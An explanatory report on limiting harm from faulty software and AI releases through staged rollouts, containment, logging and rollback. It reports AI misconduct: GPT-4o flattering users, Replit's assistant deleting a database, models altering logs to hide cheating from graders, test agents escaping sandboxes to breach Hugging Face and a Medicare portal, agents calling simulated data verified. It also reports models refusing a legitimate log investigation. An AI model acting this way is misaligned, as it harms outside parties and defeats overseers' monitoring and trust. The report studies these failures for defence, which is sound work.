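CrowdStrike, a security company, had made the same distinction between software and configuration 16 months before Cloudflare's outage. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of its program went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the files that defined which attacks the program looked for went to everyone at once. On July 19, 2024, one of these files made Windows computers crash, and any that received it in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it were at risk. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the program to check 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Four earlier updates of this type had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program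 never tried to read it and the fault could not occur. Their success was therefore no evidence about the new file, however many computers had run them. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they arrive.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Both companies would probably have caught their faults with a small first release, because a crashed computer is easy to detect. But in April 2025 OpenAI tested a faulty update on a small group first and still released it, because the update scored better on the company's measurements.

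The update made GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it released a model update. It gave the model standard sets of questions, tested it for dangerous answers and had experienced staff talk to it. It then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Results on the standard tests were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions.

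The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because people often like flattery and the test measured what they liked. In the detection formula, *p* is the chance that a case goes wrong in a way the test registers. For sycophancy, *p* was close to zero, or the fault even registered as a success. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update, which it believes probably contributed to the problem. The training and the A/B test therefore shared a weakness, so the test was not an independent check on the training.

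The only warning from outside these measurements came from the expert testers. Testers probably find something odd about many updates that turn out to be fine, so OpenAI had less reason to act on this warning than hindsight suggests. OpenAI now says that it will block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B results look good, and it has been adding tests for sycophancy. It also plans to try some updates first on volunteers who give direct feedback. A slower rollout might also have helped, because the update reached all users about a day after its rollout began, and the problem didn't become clear until Sunday.

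### Change control plans for medical devices

OpenAI had already seen favorable results when it had to decide how much weight to give its testers' doubts. US regulators ask medical device makers to settle such questions in advance.

A company that changes a medical device after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized it may have to apply again. This discourages updates to AI software. A predetermined change control plan lets the company describe certain future changes in its original application and then make them without a new one. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, lists the three parts of a plan:

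- a description of the changes the company may make
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with criteria that it must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated program had to reach the same preset targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its developers also had to test it on patients whose data they had not used for training and confirm that it did no worse than the earlier version in particular patient groups. The test used existing records, so it resembles shadow mode more than a release to a few hospitals. It can show whether the program's results are correct, but not whether doctors act on them sensibly.

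The plans cover only changes that a company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to introduce such plans under the European Union's medical device rules, points out that developers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee the changes they will make. For example, a company can easily write a plan to retrain a model on newer scans, but would find it hard to write one for replacing the model with a type that doesn't exist yet.

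Leaving a device unchanged also carries risk, because its model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices, reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 of them by June 2026 and that manufacturers generally lock them after authorization. The FDA's database of harmful events doesn't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because nobody is required to report one. A change control plan gives a company a way to correct the decline, but someone has to notice it first.

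### New AI models for a few users first

In 2026 AI companies also restricted early access to some of their most capable models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, and said in *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access "over the coming days". According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026), the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in that field. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today, October 2026).

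Releases to selected users partly serve a different purpose from a canary release. A random 1% of the public would include some people who want to break into computer systems, and one of them might do great damage with a capable model. Selecting the users keeps most such people out, but it also makes the release a poor test of the safeguards against misuse, because trusted organizations have little reason to attack them. A company can hire people to attack the safeguards, but they may not think of everything that millions of strangers would.

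A limited release is better at revealing ordinary faults, particularly among professional users who can recognize a wrong answer. The more requests those users send, the rarer the faults they can reveal. Suppose 100 organizations each send a model 1,000 requests a day. Within a day, they have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects at least 1 request in 33,000. For a fault that affects one request in a million, reaching the same chance would take 30 days, far longer than the few days OpenAI allowed between releasing Astra to its first users and releasing it to ChatGPT subscribers. If 500 million people then sent one request a week each, that fault would affect about 500 of them every week.

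A release to a small number of users can still do a lot of harm. A bank or a power company may give a model access to systems that millions of people depend on, and one error there could do more damage than thousands of bad answers in a chat window.

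## Containment: limits on what a faulty system can do

Containment uses technical restrictions to limit how much harm a faulty version can do in the cases it handles, while a staged rollout limits the number of those cases. For example, a bank can let a model read its accounts without letting it move money.

Instructions make a harmful attempt less likely, but a model may not follow them. Containment offers stronger protection because it can stop the attempt from succeeding. Replit's assistant broke its instructions and deleted a production database, which it could not have done if its password had allowed it only to read the data.

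Containment lowers expected harm if something other than the model enforces the limit, the limit covers every route to the harm, and the system can still do useful work. If the limit stops the system, stopping must also be safe.

### Six kinds of limit

The table shows how a claims agency might use each kind.

| Limit | In the claims system | Harm it bounds | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
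| Narrow credentials | The system's password lets it read claims and create payments, but not delete records | Damage to data and systems outside the task | Some tasks wait until a person grants more access |
| Isolated environment | A new version works on a copy of the database, with no network connection | Damage to anything outside the copy | The version can't send payments or look up current information |
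| Caps on spending and rate | No payment exceeds $5,000, and no more than 1,000 go out each minute | The size of each error and the number per minute | Large claims and busy days need extra staff |
| Division into independent parts | Each of ten regions has its own database and payment account | The share of claimants that a local fault can reach | The agency pays for ten sets of equipment |
| Restricted operating conditions | The system decides only routine types of claim | Errors in unfamiliar cases | Staff decide all the other claims |
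| Automatic stop | Payments halt when their number rises abnormally | The time a fault lasts | A false alarm also halts correct payments |

Narrow credentials are inconvenient because developers can't always foresee what access a task will need. A broad credential saves them from repeated interruptions, but it also increases the damage a mistake can do.

Isolation suits work whose results can wait, such as writing and testing code. It is less suited to an agent that has to book flights or answer customers. Isolation can also fail. In 2026 several AI laboratories found that their test environments had not stopped agents from reaching outside systems, so an organization should test the isolation before relying on it.

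Dividing a system helps only against faults that don't affect every part at once. The other nine regions can keep working if one region's database becomes corrupted, but the division gives no protection if all ten install the same faulty version on the same morning. The agency would therefore do better to update one region at a time.

The right cap depends on how many legitimate actions it blocks. Suppose the agency handles a million claims a day and sends the 2% that exceed $5,000 to a person. Reviewing those 20,000 claims at one minute each takes 333 hours. Raising the cap to $20,000, which only 0.1% of claims exceed, cuts the work to about 17 hours a day, but a single unreviewed error can then cost four times as much.

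### How a cap bounds a loss

Without a cap, nobody can say in advance how much a faulty program might lose. If there are limits on how fast it can act and how much harm each action can do, then

maximum loss = rate cap × harm per action × time to stop

Suppose a fault makes the claims system pay the same claims over and over. The payment software can send 20,000 payments a minute, each for $1,000, and staff need 30 minutes to notice the fault and stop it. The agency loses 20,000 × $1,000 × 30 = $600 million. But the system makes only about 700 decisions in an ordinary minute, so the agency could cap payments at 1,000 a minute with little effect on normal work. It could then lose at most 1,000 × $1,000 × 30 = $30 million.

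That figure still depends on how quickly the staff react. If the fault starts at night and they take eight hours, the agency could lose up to $480 million. If software instead halts all payments automatically after five consecutive minutes at the cap, the agency can lose no more than $5 million, however long the staff take to react.

The automatic stop will sometimes halt payments when nothing is wrong, perhaps because the agency is clearing a backlog. An hour's halt delays about 42,000 claims. If a day's delay costs each claimant $10, the false alarm costs about $17,000. The stop saves $25 million when the fault occurs during working hours, so it would break even at about 1,400 false alarms for each real fault.

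A cap on volume has to be higher than the busiest legitimate volume, so in a large system it still permits large losses. A rule about what the system should be doing can be much stricter. For example, if the payment software blocks any second payment on the same claim, the repeating fault costs almost nothing. However, none of these limits would stop the 100 ordinary errors a day in the original example, because each is a single payment of normal size.

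### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker whose trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The cause was a fault in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives a detailed account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

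In late July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with this flag reached the eighth server on August 1, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market long after the original ones were complete.

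Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but this couldn't have revealed the fault because the exchange's program had not yet begun. One late warning came before the market opened on August 1, when Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

SMARS responded to 212 customer orders with 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 89,000 a minute, at an average loss of $115 each. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The trading also moved the market. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors paid or received the wrong price.

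Knight had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but few on the orders SMARS sent out. It did not compare the outgoing orders with the incoming ones, even though another part of its system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete. A price limit did not restrict the number of trades, and it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, so enforcement was left to the staff. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

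If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the $2 million limit in about a second. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents per dollar of these positions, so an automatic stop at the limit might have kept the loss to around $140,000. Even a stop that took a minute to work would have kept it near $10 million. Such a low limit might have halted trading on some normal days, because the account also held positions from other sources. Knight already used automatic stops for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

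Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The fault had so far affected only one server, but that server could trade without limit. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so further orders activated it there too. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure that explained when to do this.

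From 2011, the SEC's market access rule required brokers to have controls to prevent orders that would take a firm past preset credit or capital limits, and erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an abnormal size. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate for both kinds of order and that the firm had not reviewed them properly. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its programs traded on leftover test data. It fixed that program but did not consider whether its other programs could also send erroneous orders.

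Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first in which the SEC enforced the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

The SEC noted that a second technician's check could have prevented the episode, but such a check protects only against installation mistakes. A firm-wide trading limit would have restricted the loss from any fault in SMARS, including faults nobody had anticipated.

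SMARS was conventional software that followed fixed rules, but an AI agent with permission to trade, pay or delete could fail in a similar way. Knight's loss depended on how fast the program could act, how much it could trade and how long it ran, and the same three factors would matter if a model misjudged an instruction. Agents can be harder to contain because they may look for another method when one is unavailable, as they did in the test by Ji and colleagues. Limiting a single command may therefore achieve little.

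### Choosing a safe state

A designer also has to choose a system's safe state. The system can stop, carry on without the faulty component, or use its last working settings.

Stopping the system is best when delay does little harm. If a trading program stops, some customers have to wait or go to another broker, but this is usually much better than millions of unwanted trades.

Running a system without a failed component makes sense if the rest of the system is still useful and safe. If the claims system's fraud detector fails, the agency could keep paying claims without it. Some fraudulent claims would get through, so the agency has to compare that loss with the harm of making every claimant wait.

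Using the last working settings, as Cloudflare's machines now do with configuration files, is best when conditions change slowly. If an agency can't calculate this month's disability benefits, it could pay everyone last month's amount and correct the differences later. But old settings may be out of date or never have worked under the present conditions. Knight's staff returned seven servers to their earlier code, which contained the fault.

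The best fallback can also depend on how much of the system still works. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, published an investigation report that includes the five fallback levels its cars used.

| What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|
| The car has a minor fault but can drive normally | It keeps working until the end of its shift |
| A safety system has a fault, but the car can still drive | It completes its trip, with stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
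| The fault puts the car's ability to drive at risk | It pulls over to the side of the road and parks |
| The main driving system has partly failed | A backup system slows the car gradually and steers it out of places such as intersections |
| The main driving system has failed completely | The car stops quickly in its lane |

A car that stops in its lane may block traffic or cause another crash, so Cruise reserved in-lane stops for the worst failures. But pulling over requires the car to detect what is around it.

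### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked just before it hit her, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

According to the *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, the company's software made the car pull over after many collisions and stay where it was after others. The choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

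The engineering firm Exponent, which wrote the technical part of the investigation report, traced the second movement to an error about where the impact occurred. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it, and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but its response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify it as a suitable place to stop.

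The car finally stopped because a much simpler check found that one of its rear wheels was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault requiring an immediate stop. This check worked even though the software had not detected that there was a person under the car.

Cruise commissioned Exponent's analysis, and Exponent says it didn't have time to evaluate all relevant parts of the software. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either. On the car's second movement, it found that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The conclusion about the initial collision deserves more caution than the one about the second movement because it favors Cruise.

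Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact. The weakness in Cruise's design was that the choice of fallback relied on the car's view of its surroundings, just after a collision in which that view had proved unreliable. After any impact that may involve a person, the car should stay still if

chance that a person is in danger from movement × harm from moving > harm from blocking the lane

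Suppose dragging a person does $5 million of harm, and blocking a lane until someone can check does $500. The car should then move only if the chance of hurting someone is below 1 in 10,000. Even software that was 99.9% sure of a harmless side impact should not have moved the car. The threshold would be higher on a fast road, where a stopped car is more likely to cause another serious crash.

Cruise was unlikely to discover the fault through ordinary driving. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only a little over 5 million. But the recall covered 950 copies of the software, and if 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, such a collision could happen about once every three and a half months to three years.

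Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car still on October 2. Its recall report includes no estimate of how often the update would make cars block traffic needlessly, so it is hard to tell how well the new version balances the two risks.

### When a whole fleet stops

A fallback that is safe for one car can be dangerous if many cars use it at once. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

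Unnamed analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop" in each car, and that the designers may not have considered what would happen if many cars stopped together. This was speculation, but a similar danger had appeared three months earlier, when Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco blackout.

The number of stopped cars matters because a company has limited staff to move them. If a recovery crew needs 20 minutes per car, it can clear one car before most drivers notice. Ten crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars, and longer if the cars blocked the crews' way.

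One remedy is to make each car able to leave an elevated road and park without help from a central server. This makes the car more complicated and requires it to keep driving after something has gone wrong, which is what injured the pedestrian in San Francisco. A company could also connect groups of cars to separate servers, so a server failure would stop only one group. That would cost more and would not help if every car received the same faulty update.

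## Logging and the time it takes to notice an error

A cap limits how much harm a fault can do per minute, but the total harm also depends on how long it takes somebody to notice. Logs can shorten that time only if somebody acts on them, and nobody acted on Knight Capital's 97 emails.

A log reduces the harm from a fault only if it contains the right information, a person or program reads it, and whoever learns of the fault can act before most of the harm is done. Otherwise the log helps only later cases, by letting investigators find the cause and the people affected.

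### How often somebody looks

Suppose the claims agency's staff review the log at regular intervals, and each review has some chance of revealing a fault. A fault that starts at a random moment lasts half an interval, on average, before the first review, and another full interval for each review that misses it. Therefore

average time to notice = time between reviews × (1 ÷ chance that a review reveals the fault − ½)

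The fault in the claims system does $100,000 of harm a day. The table shows the average harm before the staff notice it.

| Time between reviews | Every review reveals the fault | One review in four reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 7 days | $350,000 | $2.45 million |
| 1 day | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| 1 hour | $2,000 | $15,000 |

A daily review that reveals the fault one time in four is as good as a weekly review that always does. But very frequent reviews help less than the table suggests, because an hour's log contains only about four of the errors and is less likely to reveal the fault than a whole day's log. Staff also need time to withdraw the faulty version. If that takes two days, those two days cost $200,000, however quickly they notice the fault.

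### What a record should contain

| Item | Example from the claims system | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim as the system received it | Running the case again |
| Version of the model and its settings | The March model with January's eligibility rules | Connecting errors to a change |
| Output | "Refuse", with the system's confidence | Finding other cases with the same error |
| Action taken | A refusal letter, sent on March 3 | Knowing which errors took effect |
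| Approval | The name of the reviewer or automated check | Measuring whether review works |
| Information needed to reverse the action | The claimant's earlier status and payments | Repairing the harm |

Investigators can blame the wrong component if the log doesn't show where an output came from. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined records of failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the agent in charge, and the program running the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had written. People had already labeled each run with the agent they considered responsible for the failure, and in 21 of the 25 cases they had named an agent other than the one in charge.

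The information needed to reverse an action is easy to forget to record because it describes what things were like before the action. In one run, an agent needed to ask a colleague a question through a company's chat program. It changed its own account's name to the colleague's, sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Undoing the name change would require the account's old name. Wang and colleagues add that the software for running agents often doesn't record which of an agent's actions have already taken effect in outside services.

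The system should also be unable to alter its own log. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that models in its tests had sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and messages so that automated graders would not notice they had cheated. The company says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. However, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An organization should therefore keep its logs where the monitored system can't change them, either with its own credentials or with any it might find.

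### Evidence that agents ignored

An agent's record of its own work often contains enough information to catch an error before the work is finished. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share a task, such as researching a question on the web or writing a program. In the runs where the team measured when the error occurred, it was typically about a fifth of the way through, so there was usually time to correct it.

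In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or an automated check flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the fault. The agents typically changed their next step but kept the underlying mistaken assumption, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way.

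Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have followed the same plan or rule again. The team judged that a separate model, given the evidence the agents had overlooked, could have caught the error in 74% of runs, but did not rerun any of them to test this.

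Anthropic's Claude, a language model, classified all the runs, and the team has not yet measured how often people would agree with it. People had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of these Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake. This is only a rough check, because the start of an error and the decisive mistake are slightly different things.

Every run in the study failed, so its results can't show how often a checking model would raise false alarms on successful runs. Those runs may also contain contradictory evidence, such as an outdated web page that an agent was right to ignore. Suppose 100 runs in 1,000 fail, and the model raises an alarm in 74% of the failures and 30% of the successes. It would then raise 74 correct alarms and 270 false ones. The study also provides little evidence about harm to outsiders, since in 92 of the runs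 the agents changed nothing outside their test environment.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. The table is based on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | August 5 | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
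| A wrong setting corrupted text | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers, errors in code | September 2 |
| A change exposed a flaw in how the software picks the next word | August 25 or 26 (the company gives both dates) | The software sometimes overlooked the likeliest word | September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

Anthropic normally tests changes on standard questions and tries them on small groups of users first. The tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and started an investigation only late in the month. It was still finding affected models after the first fixes, and *Model output quality* (2025), its page of status updates, added Opus 3 to them on September 12.

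Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. Without such a connection, an error can be hard to detect from the overall complaint rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that users complain about 1% of normal answers and 3% of answers from the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.016%. The company would need about 2.4 million requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In practice, the normal rate probably varies by more than 0.016 percentage points from week to week, so no number of requests would be enough.

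If the log records which type of server answered each request, staff can compare the servers and detect the fault from about 300 misrouted requests. They would have that many after roughly 40,000 requests in total, about a sixtieth of the traffic they would need without this one extra field.

Averages also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic later calculated from its records that about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. It has since promised to test the quality of answers continuously on the systems that serve customers.

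### The intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

Anthropic's staff struggled to see a fault in their data, while OpenAI's staff received clear alerts about a more dangerous fault but did not recognize how serious it was.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

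| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents gain unauthorized internet access, and a team at OpenAI sees instances of this and of agents leaving each other messages |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test and decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resume |
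| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company, though it had seen related warnings almost eight weeks earlier. More logging would not have helped on June 27, because the monitoring tool worked and staff correctly traced the activity to agents in a test, but then made the wrong decision. After the July 5 alert, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know how important the messages between agents were. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

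The decision in June is easier to criticize in hindsight. Staff who run hacking tests presumably expect agents to behave suspiciously, so they learn little from an alert about such behavior. A rule agreed in advance would have made the decision easier. For example, the rule could require a test to stop after any unauthorized contact with the outside until somebody has explained it. A false alarm would then delay testing by a few hours, which is far less harmful than an intrusion at another company.

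Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, when an automated system that uses language models to sort security records linked several warning signs. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, so earlier alerts may have taken longer.

It took both companies' records to establish what had happened. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not whose agents were responsible. OpenAI was aware that its own agents had misbehaved, but it did not know whom they had harmed. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

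OpenAI also used the records to test a safeguard. It ran the automated review system from its commercial products on some of the recorded activity and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company doesn't say how many harmless actions the system would have flagged, so the result doesn't show how well it distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones.

Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behavior. But OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May, June and early July fall outside that week, so the account of how staff handled them comes mainly from OpenAI.

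### The Medicare portal: 84 days

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its records of earlier tests and training for similar behavior and found an incident that nobody had noticed. On June 19, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

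OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the portal's weakness on September 15.

84 days passed before anybody at the agency knew of the incident. OpenAI took about 54 days to find it and another 29 to report it by email, which went unread for a day and a half. OpenAI could have shortened the first period by searching its records sooner, and to shorten the second it only had to pass on what it already knew. The reporting delay mattered because only Services Australia could repair the portal. OpenAI could restrain its own agents in August, but somebody else might have found the same weakness before the repair. OpenAI apologized in *How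 we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

The agency could also have found the intrusion itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The records made it possible to determine what the agent had reached, but the findings changed. OpenAI said in a September 10 email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or credentials. It later repeated that the agent had reached no patient records, but listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An organization that receives such a report should therefore treat the first findings as provisional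 and compare them with its own logs.

### Flight recorders and the AI Act

People often compare AI logs to flight recorders. A recorder doesn't save its own flight, but it lets investigators explain a crash so that airlines and manufacturers can prevent others. OpenAI's search of its old records was useful in the same way.

Airlines also analyze data from routine flights, which international standards require for their larger aircraft. This can reveal risky habits, such as landing too fast, before they cause an accident. Routine review is even more important for an AI system's logs, because its errors can be much harder to notice than a plane crash. A claimant who wrongly loses a payment, for example, may never complain, so investigators may not know which record to check.

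The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that developers and users can identify risks and follow how the system operates (Article 12). Developers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Article 19). Organizations that use the systems have a similar duty and must also monitor them (Article 26). If these organizations have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. These duties begin in December 2027 for uses such as public benefits.

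The Act lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely. Those logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. The Act doesn't set how often anyone must examine a log, so an agency could store every record and still take months to notice a fault.

Keeping logs for six months would have given OpenAI enough time to find the Medicare incident, but that may be too short for a claimant who appeals after eight months. In aviation, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing and recorded over the two hours of sound that investigators wanted.

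The logging duties would probably not have applied to OpenAI's agents even in Europe, because the Act generally excludes testing before a product reaches the market. Yet the agents caused the damage during testing, when OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards.

### Privacy, cost and volume

The strongest argument against detailed logs is privacy. A log of benefit claims contains medical and financial details about people who may not know it exists, and employees could misuse it or thieves steal it. Limiting access reduces these risks but can slow repairs. Anthropic says its privacy rules kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults, particularly when users had not reported a problem.

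The agency can resolve part of the conflict by storing personal details separately. Staff can usually notice a fault from the model version, the type of claim, the decision and whether the claimant appealed. They need the medical details only to find the cause, and the agency can require a reason each time somebody opens them. It can also restrict what people do with a record. In the United States, for example, accident investigators may use cockpit sound recordings but may not publish the audio. These measures don't fully solve Anthropic's problem, because some faults show only in the text of a conversation. An organization may have to accept slower diagnosis to protect privacy, or ask affected users for permission.

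Storage cost is rarely a good reason to keep less data. If each claim needs 20 kilobytes, a million claims a day produce about 3.7 terabytes in six months. At $25 per terabyte per month, storing that much costs about $90 a month. Long agent runs take more space, but the time people spend reviewing the logs is still the larger expense.

Programs therefore have to read most of the logs, and their false alarms can overwhelm the staff. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age. A search that raises a false alarm on one run in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms per billion runs. At a rate of one in a million, it would produce 1,000, which one person could check in about four weeks at ten minutes each. But a search that strict will also miss more real incidents, so it suits serious, recognizable events better than subtle errors.

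Language models have made large logs easier to investigate. Hugging Face used them to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the log because it contained real attack commands, and their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

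## Rollback: restoring what an error changed

Logs can show which cases a fault affected, but somebody still has to repair them. Engineers call several kinds of repair "rollback", and an organization that confuses them may leave most of the harm unrepaired.

### Versions, data and effects outside the system

Suppose the claims agency discovers that a new version of its system has made 200 wrong decisions in two days. The table shows what the agency can do.

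| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Put the previous version back | The next 100 errors a day | All 200 wrong decisions |
| Restore the data | The agency's own records of those claims | Money already paid out, letters already sent |
| Compensate for outside effects | The money, perhaps with interest | A missed rent payment |

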